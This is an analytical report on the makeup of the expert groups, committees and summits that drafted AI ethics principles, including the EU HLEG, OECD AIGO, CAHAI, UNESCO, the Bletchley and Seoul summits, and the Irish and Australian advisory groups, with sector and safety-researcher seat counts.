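# Who Gets Invited When Governments Write AI Ethics Principles

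## How governments convene people to write AI principles

A principles document for AI is a non-binding text that sets out what AI systems, and the people who build and use them, should respect, such as fairness, transparency, safety, privacy and human oversight. Governments and international bodies issue these texts, including the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose members are mostly high-income economies) and UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. Nobody can sue over a breach, but the texts still matter because lawmakers draw on them. For example, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has written that the seven requirements in the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines were guiding its upcoming legislation on AI.

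Governments seldom write AI principles alone. They call people together in a convening, which can be an expert group, a committee or a summit. Since the first documents came out, people have argued about the composition of these convenings, meaning how seats are divided among officials, companies, academics, campaigners and others. But participants can have very different powers from one convening to the next, so a list of names is of little use without the rules on who chooses the participants, what they may do, and who makes the final decision.

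### Why the documents appeared when they did

Until the late 2010s the ethics of AI was mostly a subject for academics and engineers. Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics*, trace the change to public concern about AI in fields such as the military, medicine and criminal justice. They also worry that, because AI companies operate across borders, a few large powers might end up deciding whose standards apply to everyone. The European Parliament called in February 2017 for guiding ethical principles to complement EU law on robotics. Data protection authorities issued a joint declaration with six principles in 2018. The OECD adopted its AI Principles in May 2019, and a month later the G20 group of major economies agreed principles derived from them. China and Russia, which belong to the G20 but not the OECD, therefore accepted wording that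 came from the OECD.

The hosts also had an economic motive. In its March 2018 call for experts, the Commission cited both business opportunities for European industry and public concerns that it wanted to address "to build trust". The OECD asked its own expert group to find principles that would foster both trust in AI and its adoption. The difficulty of negotiating binding texts may help explain why governments chose ones without legal force. Daly and colleagues report that the United States, Russia and others blocked an attempt in 2018 to open formal negotiations on a binding text about autonomous weapons. A government gives up much less by agreeing to principles, and can usually agree to them faster.

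### Sorting the guests into sectors

A participant's sector is the type of organisation they come from. Government covers ministries and public agencies, industry covers companies and the associations that lobby for them, and academia covers universities and research institutes. Civil society covers non-profit groups that advocate for a public interest, such as consumer, privacy and human rights organisations. Trade unions, which represent workers, are a separate sector, as are international organisations such as the OECD and UN agencies.

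Hosts categorise participants differently. Organisations that answered the European Commission's *Call for Applications for the Selection of Members* had to tick one box for their type, with separate boxes for NGOs, trade unions, business associations and professional associations (doctors, lawyers, engineers). They then ticked one or more boxes for the interest they represented, among them industry, civil society, workers and finance. Neither list had a box for safety research, the work of preventing severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control. Safety researchers work in companies, universities and non-profits, so a member's sector doesn't show whether they have this expertise, and counting the safety researchers in a group requires looking up its members individually.

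### Four kinds of convening

Appointed expert groups are the most familiar way for governments to convene people to write AI principles. The European Commission recruited its High-Level Expert Group on AI (HLEG), which wrote the 2019 Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, through an open call from 9 March to 9 April 2018. People could apply as independent individuals, as individuals representing a shared interest, or as organisations sending a representative. Members of parliament could not apply, and the Commission could add public bodies without a call. The Commission received nearly 500 applications. The head of its digital department appointed the members and had to seek balance "as far as possible".

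The HLEG adopted its own texts. Under its rules, it was to work by consensus or, if it had to vote, decide by simple majority, and members who lost a vote could annex their reasons. But the Commission set the group's tasks, appointed the chair on its recommendation, supplied the secretariat, and declared in advance that the results would not bind the Commission. The guidelines almost immediately led to a dispute over industry's influence.

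The OECD chose its AI experts by nomination rather than application. In May 2018 its committee of national delegates on digital policy agreed to set up an expert group, AIGO, which first met in Paris that September. National delegations and the OECD's advisory committees nominated the experts, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, an article by TUAC, the body that represents trade unions at the OECD. The OECD still fills its expert groups largely this way. Its current rules allow nominations from governments and from four committees, one each for business, unions, civil society and the internet's technical community. A company or campaign group that wants a seat normally needs one of these nominations, though the secretariat and the chairs can invite extra specialists.

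AIGO did not adopt anything with official force. Its work informed a draft Recommendation, and the OECD Council, in which the member governments and the European Commission sit, adopted the final text at ministerial level on 22 May 2019. The two levels overlapped in one person, since AIGO's chair, Wonki Min, was a Korean vice-minister who also chaired the parent committee. (Since 2022 the OECD has used the abbreviation AIGO for a different body, an official working party on AI governance.)

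In a committee of states with observers, governments make the decisions and others attend on terms the governments set. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, ran one from 2019 to 2021 called the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI). Each member state chose its own representatives, and the states adopted the committee's texts.

An invitation-only summit leaves most decisions to the host. For the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, the British government chose which governments, AI companies, researchers and civil society groups to invite, and nobody could apply. The governments present and the EU agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, which addressed the risks of the most capable AI models. Britain published it on the opening day, so officials had negotiated the text before most guests joined the discussions. Company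 executives and professors could speak at the summit, but by then it was too late to change the declaration.

### What a seat allows

Depending on their role, participants may be allowed to attend meetings, speak, comment on drafts, write the text or vote on the final version. In the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, members drafted and voted. Observers could speak with the chair's permission but could not help formulate the group's advice. The Commission also ran the European AI Alliance, an online forum open to anyone, whose more than 4,000 members could comment on the draft guidelines.

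CAHAI is the clearest example of how much these rights can differ, because the Council of Europe published the committee's rules, its list of members and some of its drafting charts. The committee had to determine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible and what it might contain. This was groundwork for a treaty, not a principles document in the strict sense, but the committee did review existing ethics guidelines to see which of their principles a legal text could use.

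The Council of Europe's *Composition of the CAHAI* (2021) describes its Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) as highly representative of the diversity of AI stakeholders, with 129 representatives in total. Under the committee's terms of reference, the Council of Europe's *Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI)* (2019), only member states can vote, with one vote each.

| Category on the 2021 list | Number | How they got in | Vote |
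|---|---|---|---|
| Member states | 47 | Own government designates | Yes |
| Observer states | 6 | Mostly standing invitation | No |
| Council of Europe bodies | 24 | Standing invitation | No |
| International organisations | 9 | Standing invitation | No |
| Partner internet companies | 26 | Standing invitation | No |
| Human rights, civil society and academic organisations | 17 | Mostly by application | No |

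That leaves 82 of the 129 without a vote. The last two rows also differ in how participants were admitted. Companies that had already signed up to the Council's partnership with digital businesses were entitled to send someone, while campaign groups had to apply. The Council of Europe's *How to become an observer to the CAHAI* required the committee to agree unanimously or, failing that, two thirds of the members to request a referral to the Council's ministers. Observers paid their own expenses, which is a greater burden for a small non-profit than for Google, although the pandemic moved much of the work online.

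The labels can also mislead. The 26 "internet companies" include trade associations, a standards body and the Internet Society, and one telecoms association, ETNO, appears twice. The International Chamber of Commerce, a business organisation, is one of the 17 listed under human rights, civil society and academia. No trade union has an entry of its own. Some governments were represented by academics. Belgium sent Peggy Valcke, a law professor at KU Leuven, and Japan and Mexico also sent professors to the drafting group.

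The committee gave the drafting of its feasibility study to a smaller Policy Development Group. The Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2020) on the group's first meeting lists 20 of the 47 member states as participants, four of which sent apologies. It also lists 11 of the companies and other non-state organisations, compared with 43 on the full committee's list the following spring, though some of the 43 may have joined later. Members then volunteered for chapters. The Council of Europe's *Sub-Group drafting process*, a one-page chart of who did what, shows a pair of states leading each of the five main chapters. Hungary led two of them, so nine states led the drafting of these chapters. The secretariat drafted the rest. Two digital rights groups, Access Now and Homo Digitalis, contributed to or reviewed several chapters, as did the telecoms company Telefónica. Apple, Google, Microsoft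 and Human Rights Watch are on the list of 129 but not on the chart.

Observers at CAHAI could not vote, but some led drafting. Mexico, an observer state, co-led a chapter. In 2021, when the group moved on to impact assessment and the use of AI by public authorities, a chart from the Council of Europe (2021) listed the International Bar Association, a non-state observer, alongside Mexico as lead drafter. The Council of Europe's *Terms of Reference of the Legal Frameworks Group (CAHAI-LFG)* likewise opened a second drafting group to any observer willing to contribute "substantively to its work". An observer's seat was therefore worth much more than the voting rules suggest to organisations with staff time to spare, but very little to those that only appeared on the list.

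The states could also withdraw observers' privilege of taking part in drafting. In September 2022, CAHAI's successor, which had to negotiate the treaty, restricted its drafting group to potential parties, meaning states and the EU. Several observers, among them Homo Digitalis and AlgorithmWatch, asked to join or at least to listen. According to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023), four national delegations supported closer observation, but the committee upheld its decision. It offered the observers a full meeting before and after each drafting session, where they could comment and propose wording. In Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (2023), three civil society advocates called this a move behind closed doors and contrasted it with CAHAI, where observers had taken part in every meeting. They were writing as an aggrieved party, but the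 committee's own report confirms that the organisations had gone from drafting to commenting, though they remained observers.

### UNESCO: experts first, then states

UNESCO turned first to experts and then to governments to write its 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. In March 2020, its Director-General appointed 24 independent experts from across the world's regions, who worked online and produced a first version in about six weeks. They revised it after a public consultation from June to August, and UNESCO sent the *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) to governments that September. The experts no longer controlled the wording after that. Forty-eight member states sent comments, which UNESCO's staff worked into the draft early in 2021.

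Governments then negotiated the text, and UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) gives a fairly full record of the process. About 300 participants represented 102 member states and 49 observers. The first session, in April, covered so little of the text that the chair added three weeks of informal talks, in which delegates spent more than 40 hours on over 300 amendments to 108 paragraphs.

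The states softened some of the draft's legal language. They agreed to stop describing access to information and being informed about algorithmic processing as rights, though they kept privacy as one. At Russia's request, they added that countries would apply the Recommendation "on a voluntary basis". They also kept several passages that individual governments disliked. They retained protection for whistle-blowers despite concerns from Russia and Iran. They also retained a line saying that transparency may require sharing code or datasets where there is a threat of serious harm to human rights, although Singapore thought this sharing could compromise privacy, intellectual property and cybersecurity. Iran tried to add a reference to unilateral coercive measures (sanctions) but failed.

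By this stage the people who had written the draft could only explain it. When some states feared that one paragraph might let ethics displace human rights law, the chair of the expert group said that nobody intended this, but the delegates still insisted on ranking the law first. Non-state observers were similarly limited. An association of university teachers asked for direct support for teachers, and the rapporteur noted the request without recording any change to the text. The states' committee approved the draft and passed it to UNESCO's General Conference, where each member state has one vote. The Conference adopted it in November 2021 and kept the experts' framework of four values, ten principles and eleven policy areas.

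## Counting the seats in international groups and summits

Four international groups and summits published enough about their participants for them to be counted by sector: the European Commission's HLEG, the OECD's AIGO, the Bletchley Park summit, and the follow-up summit that South Korea and Britain co-hosted in Seoul in May 2024. The table uses each host's own categories, and a dash means the host had no such category.

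| | HLEG | AIGO | Bletchley | Seoul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments and public bodies | 4 | 33 | 27 | 20 |
| International organisations | – | – | 7 | 3 |
| Industry | 23 | 4 | 40 | 18 |
| Academia and civil society | 23 (17 + 6) | 2 (civil society) | 46 | 9 |
| Trade unions | – | 2 | – | – |
| Technical community | – | 1 | – | – |
| Invited experts | – | 13 | – | – |
| Total | 50 people | 55 people | 120 organisations | 50 organisations |

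The columns aren't perfectly comparable. The figures for the expert groups count people, while those for the summits count governments and organisations. The European Commission is counted with the states in AIGO's figures and with the international organisations at both summits. Britain left itself off the Bletchley list, while both hosts appear on the Seoul list, so on a like-for-like basis the number of governments fell from 28 to 20.

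By these counts, industry had 46% of the seats in the HLEG, 7% in AIGO, 33% at Bletchley and 36% at Seoul. Some of these shares depend heavily on how the host classified participants. AIGO's industry share more than doubles if you count its experts by employer.

### The EU's expert group: four tallies

The Commission's count comes from Breton (2022), a written answer to the European Parliament (E-004975/2021) by Thierry Breton, then the EU's internal market commissioner. He listed 23 experts from industry, 17 from academia, 6 from civil society and 4 from government agencies or other public authorities. These figures are for the group's final membership, and some members had joined or left since it published the ethics guidelines. According to the European Commission, the group's mandate ended in July 2020, more than a year after the guidelines came out.

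Journalists had already published higher figures for industry. When the guidelines came out in April 2019, Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, counted 23 people from companies among the 52 experts, or 26, half the group, with lobbying associations included. They compared this with four ethics experts and ten organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights. The English version appeared on the website of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that studies automated decision-making. It had held one of the original 52 seats but was no longer on the member list by December 2018. In 2022, EUobserver's investigation *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* counted 26 business representatives among 56 members.

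The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) mentions 52 members, but the member list at the end has 51 names. Going by the affiliation beside each name, 17 members came from companies or investment firms. These include the chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, whose affiliations were a packaging company, a media company and the programme AI Finland. Five more came from business associations: DigitalEurope, the engineering association Orgalime, the Federation of German Industries, the European Banking Federation and the Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology firms. One other member is listed only as an AI consultant, bringing the total to 23.

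Another 18 worked at universities, research institutes or think tanks. Six came from civil society groups, including the consumer organisations BEUC and ANEC, the digital rights group Access Now and an Austrian association for blind people. One came from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). Of the remaining three, one came from France's cybersecurity agency, one from the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, and one was a solicitor in private practice who advised the Polish government.

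| Tally | Members | Industry | Academia | Civil society | Public bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breton, final membership | 50 | 23 | 17 | 6 | 4 |
| Klöver and Fanta, April 2019 | 52 | 26 | not given | 10 | not given |
| EUobserver, 2022 | 56 | 26 | 21 | 6 | 3 |
| Recount, December 2018 list | 51 | 23 | 18 | 7, with the union | 3 |

Some of the difference comes from turnover. When members left, the Commission replaced them from a reserve list, choosing someone with a similar profile where it could. VentureBeat's *European Commission names 52 experts to its AI advisory board* lists BMW and Sigfox, a French network company, among the first members. By December both had left and Airbus had joined. EUobserver mentions both BMW and Airbus as members, so its total of 56 probably includes everyone who ever held a seat.

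The business associations explain another part, and here the figure of 26 out of 52 looks doubtful. Klöver and Fanta added associations to 23 company seats, but the December list has only 17 company seats, and the total reaches 23 only if the five associations and the consultant are included. Their figure of ten consumer and civil rights organisations is also hard to reproduce. Only seven members on the list spoke for consumers, citizens or workers, and the total reaches ten only if the three from public bodies are included. Breton also gave a combined total of ten for civil society and public authorities. Klöver and Fanta may therefore have started from an official breakdown that already had the associations under industry, and then counted some of them twice. This is a guess, since neither they nor the Commission published the names behind the totals. If it is right, industry's share was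 about 45%, still the largest of any sector.

The same person can also be counted in different sectors at different times. *europa.eu AI* (2018), a blog's copy of the Commission's member page from July 2018, lists Stefano Quintarelli as chairman of the steering committee of Italy's digital agency, a public body. Five months later, his affiliation was Garden Ventures, an investment firm. Over the same period, Cristina San José's affiliation changed from the bank Santander to the European Banking Federation, which moved her from the company column to the association column.

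Ethicists are even harder to count, because people in any sector can have expertise in ethics. Klöver and Fanta don't name the four ethicists they counted, but four members were philosophers or ethicists by profession: Thomas Metzinger, Luciano Floridi, Mark Coeckelbergh and Aimee van Wynsberghe. Their article also calls Virginia Dignum, a computer scientist, an ethicist. Raja Chatila, a roboticist, was affiliated with an ethics initiative run by the engineers' association IEEE, and Gry Hasselbalch came from a think tank called DataEthics. A generous count is therefore seven or more of the 51 members. A Commission spokesperson told EUobserver that the number was low because the group's work "didn't only focus on ethics". The group also had to write recommendations on policy and investment.

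### How the Commission sorted its applicants

The European Commission's tally has four sectors, far fewer than its application form had. On the form, "industry" meant only companies too large to count as small or medium-sized enterprises, which have fewer than 250 employees. Smaller firms, including start-ups, had their own category, as did finance, which covered insurers such as AXA. The final industry count of 23 seems to combine all three. The Commission grouped think tanks with universities, so most tallies count a member from the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, as academic.

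The call defined civil society broadly, as non-governmental organisations and institutions that express the will of citizens, or as individuals and organisations independent of government. Trade unions could fit this definition, and Breton's answer does not list them separately, so the official figures do not show the single union seat.

The draft guidelines don't show which members sat as independent individuals, which represented a shared interest and which were delegates of one organisation. Readers therefore can't tell from the member list alone whether a company's researcher was speaking for the company.

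Applicants for the independent seats had to declare their interests, such as recent jobs, research funding and shareholdings. If officials found a conflict, they could reject the applicant, appoint them with restrictions such as exclusion from certain votes, or move them into the category of members who represent a shared interest. In its call, the Commission promised to publish each member's declaration for as long as they held an independent seat. Breton wrote that the Commission had scrutinised the declarations, but EUobserver reports that the Commission refused a request for copies because they contained personal data.

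The Commission also appointed 52 members, though its call had planned for up to 30. According to EUobserver, internal documents show that officials had originally planned for more civil society experts and fewer corporate ones. The ETUC got its seat only after one of its member unions withdrew to make room. Its representative, Thiébault Weber, complained that members didn't even know the selection criteria. The call did publish criteria, including experience with AI, the ability to represent stakeholders and good English. But it set no sector quotas, so nobody outside the Commission could work out from the criteria how many seats each sector would get. Breton said the industry share was large because the group needed companies of different types and sizes from different parts of the economy.

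### The OECD's expert group: nomination and employment

The OECD's list of AIGO members gives each person's title, delegation and, for most, employer. Of the 55 members, 31 represented states and two represented the European Commission. The 31 came from 23 states, three of which (Russia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates) were not OECD members. The OECD's business committee had four seats, the civil society and trade union committees had two each, and the internet technical committee had one. The other 13 members were invited experts who belonged to no delegation.

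This makes AIGO look like a group of officials with a few outsiders. The picture changes if you sort the same 55 people by where they worked:

| Sector | By delegation | By employer |
|---|---|---|
| Governments and the European Commission | 33 | 27 |
| Industry | 4 | 9 |
| Academia and research institutes | – | 11 |
| Civil society | 2 | 4 |
| Trade unions | 2 | 2 |
| Technical community | 1 | 1 |
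| UNESCO | – | 1 |
| Invited experts | 13 | – |

Five of the invited experts worked for companies: DeepMind, OpenAI, the Canadian company Element AI, Telekom Innovation Laboratories in Israel, and the French software company Cosmo Tech. Counting them raises industry's total from 4 seats to 9, or from 7% to 16%. Two of the five are debatable. OpenAI was a non-profit when AIGO first met and set up its profit-making arm only in March 2019. Cosmo Tech's Michel Morvan also had a post at SystemX, a French research institute. Leaving both out gives industry 7 seats, or 13%.

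Five more invited experts were from Harvard, MIT and the French computer science institute Inria. Two came from non-profits, the AI Initiative and the World Privacy Forum, and one from UNESCO. The other academics represented governments. Japan sent two professors, from the University of Tokyo and Chuo University, and New Zealand sent a university lecturer. Canada's and Slovenia's delegates worked at research institutes, as did one of Russia's two.

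Members can be counted by delegation or by employer. The delegation is the better guide to whose interests a member was there to defend. A professor who represents Japan may well think like an academic, but Japan picked that professor and can pick someone else next time. The employer is a better guide to what the member knew and which habits of thought they brought. The invited experts had no delegation, so they can be counted only by employer. They outnumbered all the nominees of the business, union, civil society and technical committees combined.

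Even counted by employer, industry's share in AIGO was about a third of its share in the HLEG, because most of AIGO's seats belonged to national delegations, while the Commission filled the HLEG largely through an open call. The two groups still overlapped. Nozha Boujemaa of Inria was a vice-chair of the HLEG and helped run one of AIGO's two subgroups. Robert Kroplewski, the Polish solicitor, represented Poland's digital minister in AIGO. IBM and Element AI had people in both groups.

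The OECD also thanks 17 people who contributed without being members, including an official from the American trade union federation AFL-CIO, an IBM researcher, a computer science professor from University College London and two experts from the standards body ISO. Counting them would change the shares only slightly, but their involvement shows that the line between members and outside contributors in such groups is not sharp.

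### Bletchley and Seoul

Summit attendance is counted by organisation. The UK government's list of confirmed attendees for Bletchley, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), has 46 entries for academia and civil society, 40 for industry, 27 for governments and 7 for international organisations. The government called the 40 "industry and related organisations", according to *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* by UKTN, a British technology news site. UKTN classed 34 of them as technology companies and found that 20 of the 40 had their headquarters in the United States.

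The "related organisations" include the trade association techUK and the Frontier Model Forum, which leading AI companies set up to work on safety. They also include EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the Omidyar Group, which manages the investments and philanthropy of eBay's founder. Google and Google DeepMind have separate entries.

The other large category, academia and civil society, is just as mixed. Of its 46 entries, 25 are universities, research institutes or national academies. Oxford has three of these (the university, its school of government and its internet institute) and Stanford has two. Another 17 are think tanks and non-profits, from the Brookings Institution to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI. The other four fit poorly. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency is a public funding body, the African Commission on Human and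 Peoples' Rights is an organ of the African Union, Open Philanthropy is a grant-maker, and Cohere for AI was the research lab of Cohere, a company that also appears under industry.

Academia and civil society together seem to outnumber industry by 46 to 40, but only 17 of the 46 were non-profits or think tanks, and not all of those campaigned for the public as a consumer or human rights group does. Neither summit list includes a trade union.

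The Seoul summit was much smaller. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists 20 governments, 3 international organisations, 9 entries under academia and civil society, and 18 from industry, including Amazon and xAI. Industry entries fell by a little over half from Bletchley, and academic and civil society entries fell by four fifths. The ratio of academic and civil society organisations to industry ones fell from slightly more than 1:1 at Bletchley to 1:2 at Seoul.

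Six of the nine academic and civil society participants at Seoul had also been at Bletchley: the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Carnegie Endowment, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Concordia AI, the Future of Life Institute and the Montreal institute Mila. The newcomers were two Korean universities and Humane Intelligence, an American non-profit that organises public testing of AI models. The AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League, the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Mozilla Foundation attended Bletchley but not Seoul. Continuity was greater among companies, as 14 of the 18 industry participants had been in the industry group at Bletchley. Three of the other four were G42 from Abu Dhabi and the Korean firms LG AI Research and SK Telecom.

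The fourth was the Technology Innovation Institute, a state-funded research institute in Abu Dhabi that builds the Falcon language models. The Bletchley organisers had listed it under academia and civil society. Either label is defensible, since the institute is a public research body but releases models much as a company would. With only 50 participants, one such decision matters. If the institute had kept its Bletchley label, Seoul would have had 17 participants from industry and 10 from academia and civil society.

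### Finding the safety researchers

None of the four hosts had a category for safety research, so any count depends on a judgement about each organisation. A low count includes only organisations whose main work is research, policy or advocacy on severe risks from advanced AI. A high count adds organisations that do or fund a significant amount of this work alongside other activities, and individuals with a clear connection to it.

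At Bletchley, eight organisations meet the stricter test. Six were listed under academia and civil society: the Alignment Research Center, the Center for AI Safety, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Centre for the Governance of AI, Concordia AI and the Future of Life Institute. The other two were listed under industry: Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and Conjecture, a London start-up that works on keeping AI systems under control. The 40 industry entries are therefore not all companies with AI products to sell. Only about half of the eight organisations do technical research on AI models, and the rest work mainly on policy, advice or advocacy.

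The high count for Bletchley adds nine organizations, for a total of 17. Three are AI companies with safety teams (Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI), and two are the Frontier Model Forum and Open Philanthropy, a major funder of the field. The others are RAND, Mila, the University of California, Berkeley, and Oxford, all of which had researchers working on severe AI risks. The total is uncertain because the list doesn't say which Berkeley or Oxford academics came, and a few other universities could arguably be included.

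| Convening | Low count | High count | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLEG, December 2018 | 0 | 2 | 51 people |
| AIGO | 0 | 2 | 55 people |
| Bletchley | 8 | 17 | 120 organisations |
| Seoul | 2 | 7 | 50 organisations |

At Seoul, only Concordia AI and the Future of Life Institute meet the strict test used for the low count. The high count adds Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the Frontier Model Forum and Mila. Between the two summits, the share of safety organisations fell from 7% to 4% on the low count but stayed at 14% on the high count, because that count includes companies. Most of the independent safety groups had dropped off the list by Seoul, and much of the remaining safety expertise belonged to the companies developing the models.

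No member of the HLEG was listed under a safety organisation. Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped build Skype, was listed under an investment firm. But *EU ethics guidelines published*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, points out that Tallinn also co-founded the centre, and two of its researchers advised the group without being members. The high count also includes Metzinger, who helped write a passage on long-term risks for the guidelines. AIGO's two are Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, and Verity Harding, who co-led DeepMind's ethics unit, so neither was there as a safety researcher.

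### What a count of seats leaves out

The summit lists don't include headcounts, so one entry could stand for a chief executive with several staff or for a single lecturer. They also omit attendees' names and job titles, so readers can't tell whether a company sent its head of research or its head of public affairs. The Bletchley list shows expected guests, since the government last updated it on 31 October 2023, the day before the summit opened. Neither document records who spoke, for how long, or in which sessions.

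The expert groups have lists of members, but being listed didn't guarantee attendance. Under the rules of the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, the Commission could replace anyone who missed two meetings in a row, and the secretariat drew up an attendance list for each meeting. The deliberations were confidential unless the members and the Commission agreed to open them. Outsiders know who argued for what mostly from members who later talked to journalists, and those tended to be the unhappy members.

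The group also split into two working groups, one for each of its two main texts. The full group could comment on the ethics guidelines and had to adopt them, but a smaller group started the drafting, and its makeup may have differed from the 23, 17, 6 and 4 in the official tally. The rules also opened the workshops to everyone on the reserve list, and the Commission could invite members of its online forum.

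A count of members by sector does not show how unevenly positions of authority were spread. The HLEG's chair came from business, but the two vice-chairs the Commission appointed to lead the working groups were academic researchers. The Korean vice-minister chaired AIGO, and its two subgroups had four co-moderators: a Mexican telecoms regulator, an official from the US National Science Foundation, and researchers from Slovenia and France. None of AIGO's nine industry members held any of these roles.

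If the HLEG had failed to reach consensus and voted, industry members would have needed allies to win, whether or not they held half the seats. They would have been one vote short of a simple majority with 26 of 52 seats, and three short with 23 of 50. Under consensus, however, a bloc that size could hold up a text by refusing to agree, while a civil society contingent of six could do so only if the other members were willing to wait for it.

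A member's listed affiliation may be only one of several. The consumer advocate Ursula Pachl told Klöver and Fanta that the software company SAP was in effect represented three times in the HLEG. SAP had an employee in the group and belonged to DigitalEurope, and the group's chair sat on SAP's supervisory board, a role the December list omits. EUobserver found that at least nine academic and civil society members belonged to institutions with funding ties to large technology companies.

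## Who sits on national AI advisory groups

National governments also appoint AI advisory groups, usually much smaller than the European Commission's 52-member group. Ireland's AI Advisory Council had 15 members by the end of 2024, and an expert group that Australia set up that year had 12. In groups this small, one appointment changes a sector's share by seven or eight percentage points. In each country, a ministry responsible for industry convened the group, yet people from companies held about half the seats in Ireland and none in Australia.

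### Ireland's AI Advisory Council

The Irish government set up its AI Advisory Council in January 2024 for an initial two years. It found members through a call for expressions of interest and changed the membership that November after a second call. The Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment's *Membership of the AI Advisory Council* includes a short biography of each member that gives their occupation.

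Going by their main jobs, seven of the 15 members came from companies, six from universities and one from a law firm, and the last was a former trade union official. Industry's share was 47%, almost the same as in the EU's expert group, or 53% if the law firm counts as a business.

The seven company members came from very different businesses. Four founded or run small technology firms, including the chair, Patricia Scanlon, whose company SoapBox Labs makes voice technology for children. A fifth runs data and analytics at Primark, a clothing retailer that is more likely to buy AI than to sell it. The other two worked outside engineering. Emma Redmond was OpenAI's head of privacy and data protection for the EU, and Sasha Rubel led Amazon Web Services' public policy on AI for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The department doesn't say whether any member speaks for an employer.

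The department includes civil society among the members' backgrounds, but only two members account for this. Bernard Harbor used to run communications for the trade union Fórsa, where he supervised research on automation, and he sits on the board of a think tank that works on social change. Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist at Trinity College Dublin, also advises the Mozilla Foundation, a non-profit. No consumer, privacy or disability organisation had a seat, nor did any serving union official.

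Several members had already advised international bodies. Barry O'Sullivan was a vice-chair of the Commission's HLEG, Birhane served on the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, and Rubel had worked on AI at UNESCO and belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts. Susan Leavy of University College Dublin was one of Ireland's nominees to the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative. National and international groups therefore draw on some of the same people, and a view that appears in both may have come from one person.

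The council answers requests from ministers and also chooses its own topics. It speaks in public to demystify AI and promote "trustworthy, ethical and person-centred AI". In early 2025 it published recommendations to the government on AI policy rather than a set of principles.

### Australia's expert group of 2024

Australia's group had a narrower job and only five months to do it. It advised the Department of Industry, Science and Resources on the transparency, testing and accountability of AI, as the government worked towards mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses. Ed Husic, the industry and science minister, announced the group after the government responded to a public consultation on safe and responsible AI. It first met on 2 February 2024 and was due to end on 30 June.

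The trade news site FST published the names of all 12 members. Seven were university professors, including Toby Walsh, a well-known AI researcher, and Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner. Bronwyn Fox was chief scientist of CSIRO, the national science agency, and Bill Simpson Young ran the Gradient Institute, a non-profit that researches responsible AI. Aurélie Jacquet chaired the national committee on AI standards. The other two were lawyers: Angus Lang, a barrister, and Terri Janke, a specialist in Indigenous cultural and intellectual property.

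| Main job | Ireland, from November 2024 | Australia, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 7 | 0 |
| Universities | 6 | 7 |
| Lawyers in practice | 1 | 2 |
| Public science agency | 0 | 1 |
| Non-profit research institute | 0 | 1 |
| Standards committee | 0 | 1 |
| Trade unions | 1 (former official) | 0 |
| Total | 15 | 12 |

Australia's group included no technology company, union, consumer group or privacy group. Leaving out industry gave more seats to academics and lawyers rather than to campaigners. Neither country's list includes anyone from an organisation that works mainly on severe risks from advanced AI, so both groups score zero on the stricter count of safety researchers used for the summits.

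Husic said that the group "brings the right mix of skills" in law, ethics and technology. Companies were probably left out partly because the group was advising on rules that would bind them, while Ireland wanted general advice on AI policy. Australian companies had also been able to comment in the earlier consultation. The selection method may have mattered too, because an open call tends to attract people whose employers will give them the time, which companies can easily do.

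In September 2024 the Australian government published ten voluntary AI guardrails and proposed making similar ones mandatory in high-risk settings. The voluntary set is a principles document as this report uses the term, and the government issued it in its own name.

### Which ministry hosts the group

The contrast between Ireland and Australia suggests that the type of ministry hosting a group doesn't determine its mix of members, as do the hosts of four other national groups.

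| Group | Began | Host | Document that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan: Council for Social Principles of Human-Centric AI | 2018 | Cabinet Office | Seven social principles, March 2019 |
| Singapore: Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of AI and Data | 2018 | Infocomm Media Development Authority | Model AI Governance Framework, January 2019 |
| China: expert committee on governance of new-generation AI | 2019 | Ministry of Science and Technology | Eight governance principles, June 2019 |
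| United Kingdom: AI Council | 2019 | Business and digital departments | AI Roadmap, January 2021 |
| Ireland: AI Advisory Council | 2024 | Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment | Recommendations, early 2025 |
| Australia: AI Expert Group | 2024 | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Ten voluntary guardrails, September 2024 |

Five of the six hosts were responsible for business, science or technology. The sixth, Japan's Cabinet Office, coordinates policy across ministries. No ministry of justice or consumer affairs convened any of these groups, and only the Irish department had employment in its title, which may help explain why its group included a former union official. The hosts are therefore too alike to account for large differences in membership. Testing whether the host's role matters would require a group convened by, say, a justice ministry.

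The choice of chair varied more. Osamu Sudo, a University of Tokyo professor, chaired Japan's council, with Hiroaki Kitano of Sony's research laboratory as his deputy. Xue Lan, a public policy scholar at Tsinghua University, chaired China's group. Singapore chose a former attorney-general, V. K. Rajah, and Britain and Ireland each chose a technology entrepreneur.

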